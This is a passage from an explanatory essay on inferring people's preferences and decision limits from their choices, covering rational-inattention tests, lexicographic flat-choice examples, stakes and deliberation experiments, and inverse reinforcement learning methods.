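One condition is "no improving action switches", or NIAS. Whenever the person takes action a, switching to some other action b must not do better on average:

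Σ_ω Pᵢ(a, ω) uᵢ(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω Pᵢ(a, ω) uᵢ(b, ω).

If the flats B turned down were better on average than the ones B took, B could have gained by reversing every decision. A cost of attention can't explain this pattern, because reversing a decision requires no new information.

The other condition is "no improving attention cycles", or NIAC. The choices in problem j reveal something about what the person had noticed. Let R(uᵢ, Pⱼ) be the highest expected utility the person could get in problem i with the information revealed in problem j:

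R(uᵢ, Pⱼ) = Σₐ max_b Σ_ω Pⱼ(a, ω) uᵢ(b, ω).

For two problems, NIAC requires that swapping the attention between them doesn't raise total utility:

R(u₁, P₁) + R(u₂, P₂) ≥ R(u₁, P₂) + R(u₂, P₁).

With more problems, the same must hold for every cycle, in which each problem is given the attention used in the next one and the last is given the attention used in the first.

To see where this comes from, let K₁ and K₂ be the costs of the attention used in the two problems. Someone who chose their attention well satisfies

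R(u₁, P₁) − K₁ ≥ R(u₁, P₂) − K₂,
R(u₂, P₂) − K₂ ≥ R(u₂, P₁) − K₁.

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves NIAC. An observer can therefore check it without knowing the costs, as long as each attention strategy costs the same in both problems.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment by Dean and Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a 1% chance of winning a fixed cash prize. So if participants maximise expected utility, 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much to them as 5.

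People answered correctly 67% of the time for 5 points and 71% of the time for 40. Swapping the two accuracies would have earned them 0.2 points more per question at the lower reward and 1.6 points less at the higher one, a net loss of 1.4 points, so NIAC holds. These figures also imply that the extra accuracy had a cost of at least 0.2 points, since people didn't make the effort for the smaller reward, and at most 1.6, since they did for the larger one.

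### Sets of utilities and costs

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, turns these conditions into an algorithm for inferring what an agent wants. One intended use is working out the goals of an adversary's radar from the way it adapts. The algorithm looks for a utility uₘ and an attention cost zₘ for each problem m. These have to satisfy NIAS and, for every pair of problems l and m,

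R(uₘ, Pₘ) − zₘ ≥ R(uₘ, Pₗ) − zₗ.

A rationally inattentive agent could have produced the data if and only if these inequalities have a solution. They usually have many solutions, all of which explain the data equally well. The ball experiment, with four rewards, would give 20 unknowns and 20 inequalities, which can rule out some values but rarely leave only one. The observer also needs at least two problems, because with one problem any cost of attention satisfies the inequalities.

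The data constrain the costs of attention strategies the person never used even less. Caplin and Dean's reconstruction assigns every unobserved strategy an infinite cost, while Krishnamurthy's assigns a finite one. Both fit the same observed choices, but they can predict different choices at untested stakes.

A constant utility also satisfies the inequalities. If the person gets the same utility whatever happens, neither a change of action nor more attention helps, so both sides of each inequality are equal when every cost is zero. The inequalities therefore allow for someone who wants nothing, like the indifferent planner in the no-free-lunch theorem. Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring each inequality to hold by some margin ε above zero, which is impossible with a constant utility. The size of ε doesn't matter unless utilities have an upper limit, because multiplying all utilities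 and costs by ten also multiplies every margin by ten.

However, the margin wrongly rejects people whose choices never change. If someone behaves identically in problems l and m, the attention inequalities reduce to zₗ − zₘ ≥ ε and zₘ − zₗ ≥ ε, which can't both be true. An observer who applied the margin everywhere would conclude that Decider A and Decider C aren't optimising, when they had no reason to behave differently. Applying the margin only to NIAS avoids this and still excludes constant utility.

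Krishnamurthy also warns that the test is much weaker when both the utility and the cost are unknown, because arbitrary combinations of the two can satisfy the inequalities. His version allows a different utility in every problem. Caplin and Dean assume a single utility function and let the problems differ only in the available actions, as *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) notes. This stronger assumption makes it much easier to learn something about B.

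### Raising the stakes for B

Suppose B is looking for a flat for k years instead of one, and every attribute is worth k times as much. B's weights are now 4k, 3k and 2k, but comparing two flats on one attribute still costs c = 0.1. Once B knows which flat is nearer to work, looking further is worth

k/16 − 1.25c,

which is positive if c is below 0.05k. With c = 0.1, B therefore stops at the first difference as long as k is below 2, and looks further once k exceeds 2.

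| Choice between (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) | One-year lease | Three-year lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: strict priorities | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| B: moderate weights, costly comparison | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) |
| C: steep weights | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |

Under A, the walk to work comes first however long the lease is. Under C, the walk has a weight of 4k, which is always larger than the combined weight of the balcony and the lift, 2k + k. If the person switches to the flat with the balcony and the lift, the observer can rule out both A and C, assuming that all the weights rise together.

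The switch also narrows the range of possible costs. For a one-year lease, the longer search would improve B's choices by an average of 0.031 units, which isn't enough for B to do it. For a three-year lease, the average improvement is 0.094 units, which is enough. The longer search takes 0.625 more comparisons on average, so an observer who knows the weights can conclude that a comparison costs between 0.05 and 0.15. The one-year choices alone left a range from 0.05 to 0.5. Observing B's choices for leases closer to two years would narrow the range further.

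If the observer doesn't know the weights, we can set the first one to 4 for a one-year lease and write g for w₂ + w₃ − 4, the amount by which a balcony and a lift together outweigh the walk. The two records then require

g/20 < c < 3g/20.

Weights of 4, 3 and 2 with a cost of 0.1 fit, but so do weights of 4, 3.5 and 3 with a cost of 0.3, so the observer can't tell how much B cares about balconies or how unpleasant the phone calls are. But g has to be positive in every solution, so a fully informed B would give up the walk to work for a balcony and a lift, which is all a helper needs to know to choose between those two flats.

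This conclusion assumes that the utility is the same for both leases. If the weights could change with the length of the lease, the choices would also fit someone with no attention costs whose weights are 4, 2 and 1 for the one-year lease and in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 for the three-year lease. This is plausible, since people may put up with a flat without a balcony for a year but care more about having one if they are going to stay.

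The stakes test can't separate A from C, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the exchange rates between attributes unchanged. To tell them apart, the observer has to improve only the lower-ranked attributes, as in the travel survey with a wider range of prices. For example, if the distant flat had a roof terrace worth 4 to C instead of a balcony worth 2, C would take it and A still wouldn't.

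### When the cost rises with the stakes

Now suppose B dreads calls about longer leases, or landlords insist on a longer conversation before they answer questions about them. If a comparison costs 0.1k instead of 0.1, B would look further only if 0.1k were below 0.05k, which never happens. B then makes the same choices as A at every level of stakes, so we again can't tell them apart by their choices.

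The cost may also rise more slowly than the stakes. If it equals 0.1 × k^α, with α between 0 and 1, B starts to look further when k^(1−α) exceeds 2.

| Cost of one comparison | B looks further when k exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 at any stakes | 2 |
| 0.1 × k^0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 × k^0.9 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 × k | never |

The test can fail in practice even if the cost grows more slowly than the stakes. If the cost grows only with the square root of the stakes, a three-year lease is still too short to reveal the difference between B and A, and nobody signs a lease for 1,024 years.

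Krishnamurthy assumes that the cost of attention and the probabilities of the states are the same in every problem, and calls this assumption crucial. The probabilities could easily differ here. If flats on long leases are more likely to have balconies, B's search may change because the market is different.

The effort of a comparison can also depend on which options are being compared. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model the ease of comparing x and y as increasing in

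|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y),

where v is the value of an option and d measures how dissimilar the two are. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good on everything, since they then involve no trade-off. In experiments on three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when the same problem came up again if it involved the hardest trade-offs instead of the easiest.

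Suppose we measure the dissimilarity of two flats by adding up B's weighted differences. For (1,0,0) against (0,1,1), the values differ by 1 and the dissimilarity is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the ratio is 1/9. That is the lowest ratio of all 28 pairs, so the only pair on which A and a fully informed B disagree is also the hardest to compare. Even with both flats described in full, B might find weighing them up unpleasant enough to decide by the walk to work alone. Multiplying all the weights by k leaves the ratio at 1/9, so higher stakes wouldn't make the comparison easier, though they would give B more reason to attempt it. An observer who offers the same pairs at different stakes is therefore better justified in assuming a constant cost than one who compares choices from different menus.

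### What higher incentives do in experiments

The stakes test can't succeed if people are unable to pay more attention whatever the reward. Caplin and colleagues developed a test for this possibility. If a person has a fixed set of attention strategies and all of them are free, the attention used in each problem must be at least as good for that problem as the attention used in any other:

R(uᵢ, Pᵢ) ≥ R(uᵢ, Pⱼ).

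If capacity is fixed, people in the ball task should be equally accurate at every reward. NIAC requires only that accuracy doesn't fall as the reward rises. Accuracy rose from 67% for 5 points to 75% for 95 points, which was enough to reject a fixed capacity. However, this 19-fold increase in the reward improved accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

Caplin and colleagues also rejected a fixed capacity in experiments where people identified the most frequent shape or counted the balls in a display. In the ball-counting task, people could have gained up to 24% of the maximum payoff by attending as closely as they did at another reward level. The results were unclear when people counted correct equations, perhaps because they were already right more than 80% of the time for small rewards. Higher rewards made no clear difference when people judged the size of an angle, either because people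 had reached the limit of what they could see or because the rewards weren't large enough to make them try harder.

Costly attention doesn't fit all of these results perfectly either. Average choices in the shape and angle tasks violated NIAC, although sampling error may explain this. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) reports that Dean and Neligh, without assuming a form for the cost, found participants' choices broadly consistent with optimal attention.

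These tasks have a correct answer and no competing attributes. The gambling games are closer to B's problem, because each possible outcome works like an attribute weighted by its probability. When Lieder and colleagues raised the highest payoff about 40-fold, people used fewer simple procedures and put in more time and effort. The increase in incentives was smaller in absolute terms than it looks, because the researchers paid out only one of each person's 20 winnings.

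The model that Krueger and colleagues used predicted that higher stakes would make people rely less on the most frugal strategy, in which they look only at the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that seems good enough. It also predicted that they would rely more on a strategy in which they then check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. Both predictions were correct. Raising the cost of information has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a single attribute more often when they had to pay for information.

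This is good evidence that raising the stakes can reduce one-attribute choices. But the researchers again fixed the goal, so we can't infer from the experiments how many commuters who always take the faster train would start looking at fares if more money were at stake.

Unchanged choices would also be hard to interpret. *Digital Identity* reports that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied incentives, and that the most common finding was no effect on average performance. In eight of the 15 studies without a standard of good performance, higher incentives made people more risk-averse. So a person who changes their choices may be reacting to the risk instead of paying more attention, and then the observer can't treat the higher stakes as multiplying every weight by k.

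### Choices before and after fuller deliberation

An observer can also keep the stakes fixed and prompt the person to think harder. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, works out what an observer can learn from the same person's choices before and after a prompt that emphasises one of two dimensions. In the paper's example, a household can either replace a working car or give more to charity, and the prompt draws attention to the moral or religious consequences.

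Ertemel's model has three assumptions:

- Each set of choices follows a consistent ranking of the options.
- Before the prompt, the person never takes an option that is worse on one dimension and no better on the other.
- If the person reverses a choice between two options after the prompt, the new choice is better on the emphasised dimension.

Ertemel calls an earlier choice protected if the chosen option was at least as good as the other on the emphasised dimension. The later ranking can be any consistent ranking that preserves every protected choice. The emphasised dimension doesn't have to determine the later ranking, and the model requires neither a numerical trade-off nor a strict priority.

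In the flats example, one dimension is the walk to work and the other is home comforts, ranked from best to worst as both a balcony and a lift, only a balcony, only a lift, and neither. The person first makes A's 28 choices and then gets a prompt to think about home comforts. Of those choices, 22 are protected. In the other six, the person chose a flat near work over a distant one with better comforts, and the model does not determine what they will choose after the prompt.

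Three more answers can settle all six choices. Suppose the person now takes (0,1,1) over (1,0,0), as B would, but still takes (1,0,0) over (0,1,0) and (1,0,1) over (0,1,1). The other three then follow from consistency. For example, (1,0,0) must be chosen over (0,0,1), because it is chosen over (0,1,0), which is chosen over (0,0,1) in a protected choice.

The model can also be tested. If the prompt changes which flat the person chooses from a set, the new flat must have better comforts and a longer walk than the old one. If the observer increases the emphasis step by step, the person can't return to a flat they have already abandoned in the same set. A violation would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

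These results require the facts and the available options to stay the same. They therefore apply if B has both descriptions but hasn't thought much about balconies, and not if B has to ring the landlords to find out. They also don't separate strict priorities from steep weights, since neither A nor C would change any choices.

Ertemel doesn't assume that the later choices show what the person really wants, and contrasts the model with work by Breig and Feldman (2024), who interpret revised choices as corrections of mistakes. One reason to trust B's later choices is that B has thought about more of what matters after the prompt. But the direction of any change depends on the prompt. An adviser who emphasises home comforts can move B only towards the balcony, while one who emphasises the commute can move B only towards the shorter walk. If the later choices always showed what B really wants,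 the adviser could determine what B really wants by choosing what to emphasise.

Longer thought can also give an attribute more importance than it will have in daily life, so B may dwell on the balcony and then hardly use it. Asking B which set of choices to follow produces a third choice, also made in some frame of mind. Deciding under what conditions B's choices should count therefore requires a normative assumption. A helper might rely on what B chooses after a week with both descriptions, or on whether B is still happy with the flat after a year, and the two criteria could lead to different flats.

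## Learning how people decide from tasks with known goals

An experimenter who pays people by a published rule knows what they are trying to achieve. If they earn less than they could, the reason is probably how they decide. The experimenter can learn their planner from such tasks and then use it to interpret choices whose goal is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns observers who see only behaviour.

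### Learning a planner and running it backwards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried an early form of this method on simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

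The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the inferred planner and reward could still both have the wrong sign. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person's planner is close to optimal.

If some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Train a neural network on the tasks with known rewards. It receives the layout of a task and its reward, and learns to output the person's policy.
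2. Keep the network fixed. For each new task, start with a guess at the reward and adjust it until the network outputs the policy the person actually followed.

If no rewards are known, the observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses the network to guess the rewards. The observer then adjusts the network and its guesses about the rewards together.

The tests used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of agent were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The researchers planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

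| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 85–86% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | −4% to 3% |

The last method inferred almost worthless rewards but still predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls, one version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the method with known rewards. Good predictions therefore don't show that an observer has found the right goal.

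A neural network only approximates planning, and this lowered the share earned. For the optimal agent, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for agents without noise, where the exact planner beat the method with known rewards for all six, even though it treated every agent as close to optimal. With noise, the exact planner did worse for five of the six. The short-sighted agent is closest to Decider B, because it also stops looking too early. Without noise, learning its planner earned 81%, no better than the 83% from assuming perfect rationality with the same network.

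### Predicting the reward directly

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use tasks with known rewards but don't learn a planner at all. For each training task, they have recordings of behaviour and a separate list of situations labelled with the true reward. One network condenses the recordings into a summary. A second takes the summary and a situation, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

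[g(s, f(τ)) − R(s)]²,

where τ stands for the recordings, f and g are the two networks, and R(s) is the true reward in situation s. Once trained, the networks need only recordings of behaviour to predict the reward in a new task.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that is best for this average reward also has the highest expected return given the observer's remaining uncertainty, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, and so its return under the average reward equals its average return.

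The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour, and that the labelled situations cover everything the agent might encounter. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough and that training finds the best possible fit, which is hard to guarantee for a large network.

Even the best possible guess can fail to tell B from C. Suppose the training data contain many people who made the 28 lexicographic choices between flats. If half are Bs, with weights 4, 3, 2, and half are Cs, with weights 4, 2, 1, the average weights are 4, 2.5, 1.5, and (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) tie. If 60% are Bs, (0,1,1) scores higher on the average weights, and if 40% are, (1,0,0) does. The method gives every new person who made the same choices the same answer, which depends on the mix of people in the training data.

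The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The networks trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled situations. The researchers then trained a new robot on the inferred reward. A score of 1 means the robot reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer.

| Recorded behaviour | Task | Inferred reward | True reward |
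| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching towards the goal without picking anything up | Pick and place | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Circling a wrong position | Reach | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Circling a wrong position | Pick and place | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Standard methods of learning from demonstrations scored zero or less in all three cases. On the grids from Shah and colleagues, a version of the new method scored close to the maximum for every kind of agent.

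Consistent errors did less damage than noise. If an agent always aims at a point offset from its goal, the network can learn to correct for the offset, because different goals still produce different behaviour. B's shortcut is also consistent, but it makes people with different weights behave identically, so no network can infer their weights from their behaviour.

The method failed when it had too little data. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, the pick-and-place score fell to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover places that the new robot later visited, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong spots, and the robot settled there. All the recorded behaviour came from programs, as in the earlier grid experiments, so neither set of results shows how well the method would work with people.

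### Paying the lexicographic chooser

An observer needs far less data to measure a person's limit if they already know what kind of limit it is. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people with imperfect memory navigating a maze. Because the researchers knew the maze and the form of memory decay, they could estimate the rate of decay from fewer than 100 steps. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used simulated drivers' actions to infer what the drivers paid attention to.

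For the lexicographic chooser, the experimenter needs to measure how much effort a comparison takes. Suppose an experimenter shows someone pairs of imaginary flats and pays them €4 if the flat they choose is near work, €3 if it has a balcony and €2 if it has a lift. Finding out about each attribute takes about as much effort as a phone call. In the disputed pair, the flat with a balcony and a lift (0,1,1) earns €5, and the flat that is only near work (1,0,0) earns €4. Even someone with strict priorities in their own life should want the €5.

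If the person still takes (1,0,0) because looking further isn't worth the effort, a comparison costs them between 5 and 50 cents. Raising all the payments together can narrow this range, as in the test with longer leases.

Now suppose the same person chooses flats for their own weekend trips, where each attribute is worth a few euros, and makes the 28 lexicographic choices. If a comparison costs c, these choices imply that

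w₂ + w₃ − w₁ < 20c.

If c is one cent, a balcony and a lift can be worth at most 20 cents more than the shorter walk, which rules out B's weights of 4, 3 and 2. If c is ten cents, the limit is two euros, and A, B and C all remain possible. A low measured cost is therefore evidence that the person really cares most about the walk, while a high one only shows that the record is weak evidence about their values.

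Knowing the cost helps more when the person also chooses from another kind of listing. Suppose this listing shows balconies and lifts for free, but the person has to ring to learn the distance. B takes (0,1,1) over (1,0,0) without ringing. C would ring if a one-in-four chance of gaining one euro is worth more than the call costs. An observer who doesn't know the cost can't tell B from a C who finds calls too much trouble. If the paid task shows that a call costs ten cents, a person who takes (0,1,1) can't be C, because C would have rung and chosen (1,0,0).

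### When the planner doesn't carry over

This reasoning assumes that the person has the same deliberation cost and search habits in both settings. Shah and colleagues make a corresponding assumption in their method, which they call strong. They think it is reasonable for variations of one task, but they expect biases to differ between tasks because people use specialised shortcuts.

The assumption fails for some moral choices. Many people won't trade certain values, such as a child's safety, for money. In a paid game, a parent may exchange "safety points" for "price points" because no child is at risk, and may also stop at the first attribute to save effort. An observer who applies the planner learned from this game to a car purchase would wrongly conclude that the parent ignores prices to save effort, and measuring the effort more precisely wouldn't correct this mistake.

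The stakes can also differ too much between the paid game and the choice of a home. A balcony may be worth hundreds of euros a year to a tenant, so a cost of ten cents per comparison would never stop the tenant from asking about one. If the tenant still chooses by distance alone, the observer would infer a very high weight on distance, although thinking about a home may be much more tiring than playing the paid game.

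Values can influence search habits too. Someone who really puts the walk to work first may have learned to look at nothing else, and may do the same in the paid task without thinking. The observer would mistake this habit for a high deliberation cost. Neutral labels such as "red" and "blue" would make the habit less likely to carry over, but they would also make the task less like choosing a flat.

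In professional tennis, real people pursue a goal that is hard to dispute. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied where elite players aim their serves. The researchers calculated the best serving strategy against each opponent and found that most servers could significantly raise their chance of winning the service game by using it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they attribute this to mistaken beliefs about how well different serves work. Such beliefs are part of a player's planner, but there is little reason to expect them to affect how the player chooses a flat.

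Another approach infers the goal and the planner from the same behaviour, so it doesn't need to reuse a planner learned from other tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) does this with a model in which people plan further ahead in some situations than in others. The model imitated people's behaviour better than standard methods, and its estimates of planning depth were associated with individual traits. These results support the model's account of planning, but they are weaker evidence for the rewards it inferred, because the grid experiments showed that a model can predict behaviour well with the wrong rewards.

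### Choosing the most informative task

Some tasks reveal much more about a person's limits than others. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose tasks by their expected information gain,

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | data from task ξ)].

Here θ is the limit to be measured and H is the observer's uncertainty about it, so the formula gives the average reduction in uncertainty from running the task.

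The test used simulated agents that had to pick a route through a branching tree. Each click revealed the reward at one point and cost 1. The agents looked one, two or three steps ahead. A tree with two levels gave no information about how far an agent looked ahead. With five levels, exact calculations identified all three planning depths from five recorded attempts each. Six levels gave a slightly higher expected information gain, but the same test correctly identified only two of the three depths.

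When the researchers also varied the agents' memory, the best tree depended on which limits an agent had and on whether the researchers wanted certainty or few clicks. They report that even the two-level tree perfectly identified the agents with the least foresight and memory. I suspect this result only reflects how the method broke ties, because its overall accuracy in that tree was one in six, the same as guessing among six combinations.

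For the flats, suppose the experimenter thinks it equally likely that someone compares everything or stops at the first difference. If the experimenter sees only the final choices, (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) is the only informative pair, because both kinds of person choose the same flat in the other 27. If people make no mistakes, a choice from this pair settles the question, providing one bit of information. If they press the wrong button 10% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits.

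Showing this pair repeatedly could spoil the test, because someone who notices that it comes up more often than it would by chance has more reason to look beyond distance. The experimenter can avoid this by recording which attributes people compare. All 16 pairs that differ on distance then become informative, because a person who finds comparisons easy will go on to check the balconies.

The size of the payments also matters. Suppose the person still stops at the first difference when paid €4, €3 and €2, and every cost per comparison between 5 and 50 cents is equally likely. The best next step is to multiply the payments by 5.5. The person should then look further if a comparison costs less than 27.5 cents, so their answer halves the range of possible costs. Three such steps would narrow the range to less than six cents, provided the person makes no mistakes and higher payments don't change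 the cost.

### What economists assume instead

Economists who study sequences of choices usually treat the planner as known and add assumptions about the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two common assumptions. Researchers may assume that the reward follows a formula with only a few unknown numbers, or that they know the reward of one "anchor action" in every situation. In Lee, Sudhir and Wang's (2026) study of serialised fiction, the anchor action was to stop reading. The researchers set its reward to zero and measured the value of reading another chapter against it.

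We can't detect a wrong anchor from the choices used to fit the model, because the model fits them perfectly either way. But a wrong anchor can still lead to wrong rewards and predictions about new conditions. For the lexicographic chooser, we could set the value of staying in their present flat to zero, which would fix the scale's starting point but wouldn't tell us whether they had compared the balconies.

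Observing people under different conditions can replace some of these assumptions. The survey cites a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The proof also assumes a model of how people choose. The survey notes that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

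### Predictions that hold under every explanation

An observer can sometimes predict choices without knowing which explanation is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that data can identify some predictions about changed conditions even when they don't identify the model. They give conditions for checking whether a prediction is identified, including predictions about changes in the available options.

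*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a related result for comparing policies. Suppose people choose better actions more often, following the standard formula with a noise level of 1. The logarithm of the probability that they take action a in state s is then

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the value of being in a state. If we add this up along a sequence of actions, with later steps discounted, the V terms cancel except for the value of the starting point. That value is the same for every policy. An observer can therefore use the logarithm in place of the unknown reward to work out how much better one policy is than another in the same environment.

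This works only if the formula describes how people choose, and it doesn't describe B.

Other predictions about the flats hold under all three explanations. Suppose the city requires a lift in every building. The flats then differ only in distance and balconies, and A, B and C all choose the one nearer to work whenever the distances differ. This holds whether they see full descriptions or B has to pay ten cents per phone call. A planner can therefore predict whether the new rule would draw these people to distant flats without finding out why they choose as they do.

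The explanations predict different choices if the city instead pays for balconies and lifts only in distant buildings. If the listings show everything, B moves to a distant flat with a balcony and a lift, while A and C stay near work.
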